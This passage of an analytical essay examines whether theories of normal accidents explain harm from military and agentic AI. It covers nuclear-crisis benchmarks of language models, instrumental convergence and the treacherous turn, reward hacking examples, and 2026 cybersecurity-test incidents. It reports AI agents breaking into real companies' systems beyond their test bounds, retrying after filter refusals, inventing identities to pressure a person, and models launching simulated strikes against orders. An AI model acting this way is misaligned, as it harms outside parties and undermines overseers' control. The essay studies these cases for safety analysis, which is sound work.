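The MPs, whose answers matter most for policy, put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent under either explicit threat, yet were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The study did not test either explanation. The nine-point difference also amounts to only about ten of the 117 MPs, and because they had seen both versions, some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

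Making the threat explicit seems to have mattered more than automating it. The MPs' average estimate rose from 34 percent after the vague warning to 38.5 percent after the explicit threat, and automation added almost nothing. Automation also did not have the political drawbacks the researchers had predicted. The public felt no more threatened by Russia than after an explicit threat without automation, and support for military spending did not rise.

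The experiment measures how people react to a threat, not how often an automated launch system would malfunction. It also had intelligence agencies confirm that the system was on, whereas a real government would face the serious practical difficulty of convincing its enemy of this. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls such systems incredibly dangerous but warns that states may be tempted by them anyway.

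This temptation adds to Perrow's account of tight coupling, which mostly describes slack as something designers give up to save money or keep a plant running. Here the government would want to give up slack, because the threat is credible only if nobody has time to call off the launch. Adding a delay or a human check, as is usually advised, would defeat the purpose of the system. In the scenario, the trigger was a report from Russia's own warning sensors, so a false alarm could set off the launch even if NATO had done nothing.

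### Language models in simulated crises

Governments seem far more likely to use AI to draft assessments and options than to let it launch weapons. How language models answer questions about nuclear crises therefore matters even if governments keep every pledge.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models from American and Chinese developers. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about acquiring nuclear weapons, stopping others from doing so, and arms control. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and added sentences that raised the stakes, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 answers in all.

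In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, from another Chinese developer. Nearly all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers, and Claude never recommended it. Google's Gemini chose restraint most often, in 58 percent of answers, but also chose nuclear use most often.

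On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. The difference could reflect bias or a reasonable reading of the two countries' policies, and the researchers say their design cannot distinguish the two. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike increased how often three models chose a nuclear option, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

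The variation in the answers is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to use such a model as an adviser. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five on a certain question, and three officers each ask it once, there is about a 49 percent chance that at least one of them gets that recommendation. An officer who already favors a threat could keep asking until the model recommended one.

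Jensen and colleagues acknowledge the benchmark's limits. It has no human baseline, so it can't show whether experts would be calmer or more consistent than the models. Its multiple-choice questions leave out much of what diplomats do, such as sending private signals or asking for more information. In a small sample where models could reject the listed options, they did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers. The results apply only to the model versions tested, answering in English.

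Other researchers have had models play out simulated crises. Jensen and colleagues summarize a simulation by Kenneth Payne in which models led opposing states over many turns. The norm against nuclear use did not restrain them, and threats usually provoked escalation instead of concessions. Max Lamparth and co-workers simulated a US-China crisis without nuclear options and found that models could be more aggressive than human experts. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study by Rivera and others in which all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, though violent actions remained less common than peaceful ones. They also report that Xu and others found that some of 12 newer models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

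Payne's results look much worse than the benchmark's, but models in the benchmark answer only one question, whereas Payne's models had to respond to an opponent who was also responding to them. A model that seldom chooses nuclear use when asked once could still choose it after twenty rounds of threats and replies.

### Why a tendency to escalate is not a normal accident

Suppose that a headquarters uses a model that recommends nuclear threats too readily in every crisis and for every user. If a president followed one of these recommendations and a war began, the catastrophe would result from the consistent behavior of a single component. It would not be a normal accident, because no separate failures would have interacted. An evaluator could have measured the tendency before anybody installed the model. As with a relief valve that is known to stick, the remedies are to replace the component,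 correct for its fault or do without it.

If a model's answers vary randomly and it recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, testers can estimate that rate even though nobody can predict the next answer. Whether the behavior is a fault depends on what the developers wanted. The model may have learned to value firmness from books on strategy and be applying that lesson correctly.

Cases are harder to classify when models respond to each other, as in Payne's simulation. Evaluators could test whether the problem lies in a single model or in the interaction by running each model alone on every message it received during the game. If it makes the same aggressive choices in isolation, the problem is in the model, but if each answer looks moderate and only the exchange as a whole escalates, the problem is in the interaction. Even then, the strict definition of a normal accident might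 not apply, because there may be no failures to combine, as in the stock market crash of 2010.

A tendency to escalate can still contribute to a normal accident. Suppose a flaw in shared software makes the satellite and radar channels report the same false launch during a real crisis. The model, which tends to escalate, recommends putting missiles on alert, and the duty officer agrees because two supposedly independent sensors reported the launch. The other side's satellites then detect the missile crews preparing. Testing the model alone would have revealed its tendency to escalate, but not the software flaw or how the other side's sensors would respond.

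## Systems that cause harm by pursuing their own objective

A model that recommends nuclear threats too readily has a fault that testers can measure, and it does nothing to get its advice accepted. An AI agent, by contrast, chooses a series of actions to reach a goal. If the goal is wrong, the agent may also act against obstacles, including safeguards and people trying to correct it.

Perrow did not develop normal-accident theory to explain systems that cause harm by pursuing their own objective. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve had no objective, the operators wanted the plant to be safe, and the harm came from several failures that happened to coincide. A system with a misaligned objective can cause harm even when every part works, and if someone blocks one way of pursuing that objective, the system may use another.

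*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives a harmless example from a video game. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat race in which players also score points by hitting targets along the course. The program found a spot where it could hit three targets over and over. Its boat circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and never finished the race, but the program still scored more than it could have by racing properly.

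The designers had failed to foresee an interaction between the scoring rule and the layout of the course, as a follower of Perrow could point out. But training, rather than bad luck, pushed the program towards the loophole and kept it there, because training rewarded points.

### One combination in a million

Suppose a machine has six controls with ten settings each, and exactly one of the million combinations is harmful. If faults set the controls at random, the chance of hitting that combination at least once in 1,000 independent trials is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000, or about 0.1 percent.

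Now suppose a program sets the controls. It scores all million combinations against its objective and uses the one with the highest score. If the harmful combination scores highest, the program picks it every time, no matter how rare it is.

Most of the argument depends on that "if". If the scores were unrelated to harm, the harmful combination would score highest only one time in a million, and the program would be far safer than 1,000 random trials. The danger comes from objectives that leave out something people care about, because ignoring it often improves the score. A program that plans convoy routes for speed alone will send trucks over a bridge too weak to hold them if that route is the fastest and nobody has included weight limits.

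The program also has to be good at searching. It would find the harmful combination 0.1 percent of the time if it examined 1,000 combinations chosen at random, and half the time if it examined half a million. A more capable program can therefore be more dangerous even if its objective stays the same.

Repairs also work differently in the two cases. Suppose there are ten harmful combinations, which have the ten highest scores, and engineers find and block nine.

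| | Chance of harm in 1,000 random trials | Chance of harm from a full search |
|---|---|---|
| **One harmful combination, scoring highest** | 0.1% | 100% |
| **One harmful combination, scoring second** | 0.1% | 0% |
| **Ten harmful combinations, scoring highest** | 1% | 100% |
| **The same ten, with nine blocked** | 0.1% | 100% |

The engineers have removed nine-tenths of the risk from random faults by blocking nine of the ten harmful combinations. This kind of learning could stop Perrow's accidents from being inevitable. But blocking nine combinations does not reduce the risk from the searching program, because it uses the tenth instead. The engineers would have to block all ten, or change the objective so that harmful combinations no longer score well.

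Tests can also mislead. If the engineers lock two of the controls during testing, and the harmful combination needs one of them unlocked, no test will produce it. The program will then pick that combination on its first day in service. The same oversight would matter much less if faults were random, because each trial in service would have only a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong.

The example is deliberately extreme, because real programs seldom examine every possibility. It is also encouraging, because a program with a good objective, unlike any arrangement of valves, avoids harmful combinations as reliably as a program with a bad objective finds them.

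### Why a goal might lead to resistance

The boat in CoastRunners exploited a loophole, but it didn't resist anybody. The argument that more capable systems would resist people goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracted them. The *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) is a transcript of his presentation of the paper at a conference in March 2008. An earlier speaker had discussed the ethics of military robots and suggested that some of the audience might have preferred chess machines, so Omohundro explained why a chess robot could be dangerous.

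Suppose a chess robot's objective is to win as many games as possible. It can't win games after it is switched off, so any plan that lets somebody switch it off scores very low. Extra computers would help it win, so plans for getting them score well. It would win fewer games if somebody changed its objective, so plans that protect the objective also score well. Omohundro doubted that engineers could solve the problem with restrictions, because a capable system would "treat any barriers as problems to solve".

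Omohundro also needed a reason to think such systems would pursue their objectives consistently, and he took one from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep traveling in circles, spending money and never ending up better off. He argued that a system able to improve itself would remove such inconsistencies and come closer and closer to maximizing a single score.

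The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the argument into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not have goals that people would recognize as sensible. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's examples include staying in operation and keeping one's present goals.

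Bostrom's view of what people can predict is almost the reverse of Perrow's. In a normal accident, nobody foresees how the failures will connect. Bostrom thinks that people could predict some of what a highly intelligent agent would do even if they knew almost nothing about its final goal, and that they could do this better the more intelligent the agent was. For example, they might know that it would try to avoid being switched off, but not how it would do so.

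A goal alone does not make a system resist being switched off, as Omohundro's own example of chess programs shows. They have beaten the best human players for about two decades, and none has resisted being switched off. They search only over moves on the board, which do not include switching off the computer. Omohundro's argument applies to systems whose options include actions in the wider world and that can predict how people will respond to those actions.

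Such a system might also have a reason to behave well for a while. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a future in which driverless trucks crash and a military drone fires at innocent civilians. Engineers build smarter systems, which make fewer mistakes, and everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more capable system in a sealed environment, where it behaves perfectly because it is still too weak to gain anything by misbehaving. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn".

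If he is right, what a good safety record shows depends on the kind of system. A thousand successful trials of a machine with random faults are evidence that its failure rate is low, but a thousand successes would not help anyone tell whether a system's objective was safe if the system would behave well in testing either way.

Bostrom adds that a system might malfunction on purpose. Engineers investigating the failure would believe they had learned from it, trust their next design more, and perhaps give it a similar objective. People who study accidents assume that the evidence, however confusing, was not created to mislead them.

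### How far would a system go?

Omohundro and Bostrom were reasoning about machines that did not exist, and many philosophers remain unconvinced. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks their argument conflates three claims. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would actually pursue it. The third, which is also needed to predict a catastrophe, is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

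Thorstad accepts the first claim and denies that the others follow from it. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An AI system could likewise have several goals that limit one another. It could also be only slightly misaligned, for example by placing a little too much value on people drinking green tea.

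Thorstad is also skeptical of the experimental evidence. In one experiment, an agent learned to collect keys when its developers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad says that examples like this often involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of misalignment a catastrophe would require. He also considers an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives tumors to everyone alive so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would do this. The answer was no, with sensible moral reasons.

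That answer is good evidence against the old worry that a machine would be too literal-minded to understand what people meant. It is weak evidence of how a system would act, because a system with a dangerous objective and some skill at predicting what its developers wanted to hear would also have said no. Answering a question about an obviously monstrous plan is also much easier than noticing, 200 steps into a difficult task, that the next step gets around a rule.

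Thorstad's distinction is still useful, and in military settings it makes the worry more modest and more plausible. A system that controls weapons or reports on them can do great harm without seeking power over humanity. An agent could do such harm by switching off a single check because it was slowing the agent down. This requires a mild form of Thorstad's second claim and doesn't require the third.

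### Accident, misuse or neither?

Researchers disagree about whether to call this kind of harm an accident. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes a common division of AI risks into misuse, in which people use AI unethically, and accidents, in which AI systems behave in unintended ways. By this definition, harm from a system that pursues the wrong objective counts as an accident, as does harm from a self-driving car that misreads the road.

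Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that the division leaves out a third category, structural risk, in which technology changes the situation so that sensible people make dangerous choices. One of their examples is the European railways of 1914. The trains ran as their owners intended, but mobilization plans depended on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly and could not mobilize halfway. Some historians think this helped to start the First World War. Similarly, AI that helped one country find another's missile submarines could push both towards striking first, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

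Structural pressure can also contribute to what looks like a technical accident. Investigators found that the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to stop, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that a car that braked too readily would compare badly with competitors' cars.

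Hendrycks and colleagues separate cases that Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition of an accident groups together. They sort catastrophic risks into malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs, whose causes they describe as intentional, structural, accidental and internal, respectively. They explain organizational risks using Perrow's work and the examples of Chernobyl and *Challenger*. They argue that rogue AIs, which pursue goals against human interests, are a risk unique to AI, while other dangerous technologies also carry the other three.

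One of their examples belongs in two of these categories. Researchers at OpenAI were training a model to give helpful, uplifting answers when someone tidying the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training rewarded the opposite of what they wanted. Nobody stopped the training overnight, and the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an organizational accident, which fairly describes how it began. But it also produced a model with a misaligned objective, and the training procedure had worked as it should with the reward it was given.

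An ordinary slip can therefore create a misaligned objective, and a misaligned objective can contribute to a normal accident, so it helps to separate how a problem started from how it does harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly treat misalignment, misuse, organizational failure and competition as separate starting points, and insist that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe is not evidence for the other steps.

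Some of the disagreement is about blame. Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* argued over whether a catastrophe that was unintended but caused by negligence should count as an accident. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought that calling it an accident doesn't excuse anyone when a company has released a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

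There are several reasons to think that existing theories of accidents already cover systems that pursue their own objectives, though this is a harder question than which label is right.

### Parts that meet the wrong requirements

In Nancy Leveson's approach to safety, an accident can happen even when nothing has failed. Leveson and colleagues treat safety as a problem of control. Engineers identify constraints that a system must never violate. For example, the power must be off whenever the door to a high-power source is open. An accident happens when nothing enforces a constraint adequately. A switch can enforce a constraint, but so can managers, regulators or the way a company develops its products.

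Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this approach to AI. It lists what any controller needs, whether a person or a program: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act on the system, a way to observe it and a model of how it behaves. The boat in CoastRunners had the last three, at least in rudimentary form, but its goal was wrong. Dobbe also cites Leveson's finding that nearly all serious accidents involving software over about 20 years came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. On this view, a misaligned objective is another example of a flawed requirement.

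Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a separate subject. They think the idea draws attention away from the organizations, incentives and connections through which real systems do harm.

An American healthcare program meant to find patients who needed extra care used past healthcare costs to estimate how sick they were. Black patients had lower past costs than equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated their needs. Hendrycks and colleagues present this as a case of AI gaming a stand-in for the real goal. Kroll and colleagues present it as a failure by the developers, who were worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it. The second description is better here, because the program predicted costs as its developers had asked and did not search for a loophole.

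Leveson's approach deals with a large part of the problem, partly because it doesn't depend on motives. Requiring a physical key for a launcher protects against a short circuit, a confused operator and a misaligned agent.

Checking the written requirement helps less when the requirement is correct. The agent that collected keys was rewarded for opening chests, which was what its developers wanted, so an engineer would have found no mistake in the requirement. But collecting keys and opening chests went together during training, and the agent learned to value both. When it reached a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

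The parts in Leveson's examples also don't look for gaps in the constraints. The Mars Polar Lander shut off its engines because of a gap in its requirements, but if somebody had closed that gap, the lander would not have looked for another. A misaligned agent might look for another way around its constraints, such as sending the person with the launch key a convincing report that the key was needed. Kroll and colleagues advise investigators to assume in general that the people running a system acted in good faith. This is sensible advice about people, but it doesn't help them assess a program that scores better when investigators are wrong.

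### Officers who altered the evidence

A defender of the older theories could reply that organizations have always had members who don't act in good faith. Sagan found that officers at Malmstrom had broken the safety rules and that somebody had then altered the evidence. Kroll and colleagues count active concealment of risk, and a culture where nobody wants to hear bad news, among the usual conditions for disaster. Theories of organizational accidents that can include people who hide things from their superiors can perhaps also include programs that do so.

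Concealment doesn't require a wish to deceive. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, developers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering, so it saw no dry plants while the plants dried out. A headquarters that judges its units by the number of faults they report may likewise find that its officers report fewer faults while the faults themselves go unfixed.

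Sagan argues that organizations fail to learn because somebody benefits from hiding the errors. His explanation therefore applies to a misaligned agent with little change. It also applies to the agent's developers and users, who have interests of their own. A company that has just sold a system to an army may not look hard for signs that the system is misaligned.

But Sagan relied on knowing roughly what soldiers want. An officer may care about promotion, avoiding blame or getting missiles into the air quickly, and investigators can ask who gained from a cover-up. Investigators are less able to do this with an AI system whose objective came out of training, because they don't have the same familiarity with what it wants. The officers at Malmstrom also had strong reasons to avoid starting a nuclear war by mistake, which limited how far their interests could diverge from everyone else's. Bostrom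 argues that an artificial agent need not share any of the motives people take for granted.

A cover-up by 20 people can fail because one of them talks, whereas 20 copies of a model with the same objective might all leave out the same fact. But investigators can copy a model and question it thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, which they could never do with an Air Force officer. It isn't obvious whether the people or the models would be harder to investigate.

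This reply also defends Perrow's theory less than it seems to, because Sagan was the one who added conflicting interests to it. Complexity and coupling explain neither the cover-up nor a misaligned agent, though they may affect how far the damage spreads.

### The enemy as a searcher

Scharre's account of autonomous weapons comes closest to the example of one combination in a million, because it includes an enemy who looks for untested conditions and deliberately creates them. Military analysts who take this seriously no longer assume that failures combine at random.

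Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the same habit of thought to AI companies, which they call a "security mindset". It means taking an attacker's point of view and planning for the worst case instead of the average one. They cite KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than amateurs do. Researchers looking for ways to beat it found a flaw that let amateurs win consistently. The flaw might never have appeared in millions of ordinary games.

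This reply captures the most important feature of the problem, that something is searching for the weak point, but leaves out where the searcher is. An enemy has to get a signal, a virus or a missile into the system from outside, and armed forces work hard to prevent this. A spy would be a better comparison than an enemy drone, because an AI agent is already inside, with passwords and permissions that its operators gave it to do its job.

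Commanders know that a spy's side wants them to lose, so they treat anything that helps that side as suspicious. A misaligned objective, however, may match the commanders' own almost all the time. An agent that schedules aircraft repairs and has learned to maximize the number of aircraft listed as ready will usually do this by getting aircraft repaired. It diverges from what the air force wants only when changing the list is easier than repairing the aircraft. The agent has no hostility that anyone could detect, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a system can be dangerous without hostility or consciousness.

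### Is military AI too narrow to have aims?

The simplest objection is that none of this applies to the systems that armed forces actually use. The objection is correct for weapons like the HARM missile, which homes in on radar signals for a few minutes, and the Patriot battery, which sorts objects into categories. Neither makes plans, and neither could predict that an operator was about to switch it off or act to prevent it. When weapons like these kill the wrong people, the theories of Perrow, Ding and the high reliability school are the right ones to explain why.

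However, a narrow system can have a misaligned objective. The program that played CoastRunners could only steer a boat in a game, and it still pursued points at the expense of the race. But it had no way to affect the people running it, and narrow systems in general have few means of stopping people from changing their objectives.

Defense ministries have also been buying general-purpose AI systems. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, to develop AI agent workflows for a range of missions. That December, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gave its staff access to Google's Gemini. France's armed forces ministry reached an agreement with the French company Mistral AI at about the same time. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese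 military had adapted Meta's Llama model for intelligence work.

These purchases show that armed forces use general-purpose models, or plan to, but not that the models have dangerous objectives or that any of them controls a weapon. A model that can only summarize documents on request is in much the same position as a chess program.

An agent has more options because its operators can connect the same model to tools that let it search files, write and run programs, send messages and check the results. The model has also learned a great deal about people from its training text, including how they supervise one another. A repair-scheduling agent could change the readiness list and write the email explaining the change. The objection that military AI is too narrow therefore depends on what an agent can reach, which an administrator can change in an afternoon.

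HSToday, a homeland security publication, similarly argues that as AI spreads through tightly coupled systems in critical infrastructure, attention must extend beyond accidents and misuse to how the AI itself makes decisions.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a better version of the objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, not normal in Perrow's sense. They argue that the people who decide what an agent may do will not trust it with consequential decisions until it has performed reliably in less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its developers would withdraw it for repair long before anyone let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI systems as a real engineering problem that developers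 can work on with tests and monitoring, and they see no reason to think it insoluble.

Bostrom's treacherous turn is an answer to this argument, since a sufficiently capable system would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that he has described a possibility without showing that it is likely. The writer Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raised a more practical difficulty in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argued that doctors, lawyers and officials were already using chatbots in serious work without waiting for their institutions to decide that it was safe.

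Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and has dynamics of its own. That omission matters here because their argument depends on organizations that can wait until a system has proved reliable, and on early tasks that resemble the later ones. In peacetime, an army can let an agent schedule aircraft repairs for two years while staff check every entry in its records against the aircraft in the hangar. In a war, commanders will want far more aircraft ready, spare parts will run short, and nobody will have time to check. Recording an aircraft as ready will then be much easier than repairing it, perhaps for the first time since the army installed the agent.

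## AI agent incidents that fit both explanations

The repair-scheduling agent is invented, but in the summer of 2026 four AI developers disclosed real incidents in which their models had entered outside companies' computer systems during security tests. The tests involved no weapons. In most of the incidents, the testers made a mistake and the agent carried on with its task when it should have stopped. The incidents could therefore be accidents of Perrow's kind, harm from a misaligned objective, or both.

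The first report came from OpenAI, which disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its records and described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which contains by far the most detailed evidence on any of these cases. The assessment is a company's study of its own product, though Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate.

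### What went wrong in the Claude tests

In all four incidents, a Claude model was playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of information. The security firm Irregular had built the exercises. Because of a configuration error, the models could reach the open internet, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew.

Anthropic had also wrongly told the models in writing that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and it had not said which systems were off limits. An agent that took this literally had some reason to treat anything it could reach as part of the simulation.

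The models then discounted evidence that the internet was real. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model the evidence from that run, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified only 1 percent as real in its written reasoning. The comparison is a bit unfair, because researchers asked the copies directly and nobody asked the model during the run. But in 72 percent of cases the model did address the question in its reasoning and described the evidence as part of the simulation.

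The other three models went wrong in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, in four separate runs. Its reasoning acknowledged that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test system shut it down after 24 hours. It went looking elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognized a real company's name.
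- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to quit, but a second configuration error had disabled the quit command. It tried seven more times and eventually entered an outsider's system.

The Opus 4.6 case comes closest to a system accident. It combined a clumsy change to the network, a quit command that didn't work, an open connection and a false statement in the instructions. Each was fairly ordinary, and nobody had considered them together. But Perrow's other condition, tight coupling, is missing from all four cases. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so anyone watching would have had plenty of time to step in. Anthropic did not find the January Opus 4.6 incident until August.

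Anthropic changed its explanation as it learned more. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). By 31 August it blamed both its security and the models' behavior (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September it conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

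Three questions help to separate the explanations.

### Would the harm remain if everything else had worked?

Anthropic thinks none of the Claude incidents would have happened if the test machines had been isolated as intended. This is hard to dispute, because a model can't get into a company's systems without a connection to them.

Asking whether an agent would have caused harm if everything else had worked is a flawed test, because "everything else" includes containment, and strong enough containment makes any agent harmless. A containment failure can explain how an agent was able to cause harm, but not why it acted harmfully. A better test would be a case in which someone deliberately removed the containment.

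The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an incident in August. According to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards, as was standard in its testing. Agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models then took harmful actions against real people and organizations, and one agent invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, also caused trouble in a case where the connection was open by mistake, so that mistake cannot be the whole explanation.

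The Meta and Google cases resemble Anthropic's. Meta said in August that one of its models had reached the internet because of a configuration error in Irregular's testing and had broken into another company's service. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Irregular had unintentionally left internet access open and given its fictional company a name that matched a real web domain. In both cases, blocking internet access would presumably have prevented the harm.

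Three competing developers had relied on one contractor to keep their models contained. This shared dependence closely resembles a common-mode failure, and it fits Perrow's theory better than anything the models did.

### Does the behavior return in a different setup?

Changing the setup should usually prevent harm that comes from a chance combination of faults, while harm that comes from what the model is pursuing should recur wherever the incentive is the same. In at least three of the Claude incidents, the model had a clear incentive because it was stuck on its assigned target and could continue only by looking elsewhere.

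Anthropic recreated this incentive in new simulated exercises that could be solved only by going out of bounds. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent. The behavior also appeared outside security work, in software and data tasks that no model could finish without probing or breaking the limits of its test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in about 60 percent of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did.

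In the reverse test, the researchers kept the setup and removed the incentive. They replayed the internal research model's run from the point where its target had shut down, but told it that it could end a broken task without penalty. It quit every time within four turns. When they replayed the run from a later point, after the model's reasoning had turned to whether the internet was real, it quit in 40 percent of replays. This is good evidence that the pressure to finish caused much of the model's behavior.

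Another set of replays tested whether Mythos 5 had simply been misled. Just before the model committed to publishing the software, researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which its reasoning included the possibility that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model went ahead about 45 percent of the time with or without this evidence. It stopped taking that route only when told explicitly that the system was live on the public internet, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of those replays. A person who had believed a false briefing would probably have reacted to much weaker evidence.

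Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It acted against the real company in about 69 percent of unaltered replays. A notice that access was forbidden cut this to 23 percent, and nearly all of the remaining actions were only reading. A firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The fault looks more like a missing rule, which Leveson would call a flawed requirement, and writing the rule down could fix it.

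These experiments have weaknesses. Each replay starts by showing the model its own earlier misconduct, which may encourage more. In the rebuilt exercises, an AI auditor tried to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are probably too high. The models also caused severe harm in those exercises only when their reasoning correctly called something in the simulated setting fake.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training, but it regrets leaving out some tasks it had developed that rewarded a model for accepting that a job was impossible. It dropped them from the training of the final Mythos 5 partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Its employees also found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now thinks the omission probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. Ding's theory, which traces accidents to choices made during development, explains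 this part of the story better than either explanation under test.

### Does the system work around correction?

Nobody tried to correct the models during the incidents, because nobody had noticed them. The evidence therefore comes from replays here too.

When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in bounds, it stopped immediately in 90 percent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it read. If it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40 percent. Anthropic calls this "momentum." The drop suggests that the reminder lost its effect over those turns, rather than that the model resisted it.

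The results for blocking are more worrying. The filter in Anthropic's coding product, which refuses dangerous actions, would have denied 66 percent of what Mythos 5 did. In a limited number of replays, the model often responded to a refusal by trying something similar. Its changes were fairly simple, and Anthropic expects the filter would have held. Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack after a refusal, and the research model rarely continued. Any persistent program retries, so retrying is weak evidence of a misaligned objective unless the program takes account of whoever is blocking it.

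Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight in these four cases, and no goal beyond the assigned task. Two results complicate this slightly. Mythos 5's answers acknowledged possible harm 27 percent of the time when researchers told it that its operators would not read them, compared with 13 percent otherwise. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which led the program to classify everything as simulated, and about half when it could not. There is no evidence that the model was trying to hide anything.

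Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes the AISI case as involving a lot of deception. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases that combined overreach with deception, five of which might have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs.

| | Would the harm remain if all else worked? | Does it return in other setups? | Does it work around correction? |
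|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos 5** | No here, but it also did harm with intended access | Yes, often | Sometimes, in simple ways |
| **Internal research model** | No | Yes in replays, unless it could quit | Rarely |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | No | Yes, unless somebody forbade it | Rarely |
| **Early Claude Opus 4.6** | No | Not tested in depth | It tried to quit |
| **Meta's model** | Probably not | No public answer | No public answer |
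| **Google's Gemini** | Probably not | Three runs, no public replays | No public answer, but it stopped by itself |

The gaps for Meta and Google matter. Meta promised a report on its investigation. Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. It also said that Gemini caused no damage and that this was not misalignment. Google may be right, but Anthropic said something similar in July, before it had run the replays. The research model's run is another reason for caution. That model also stopped by itself, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

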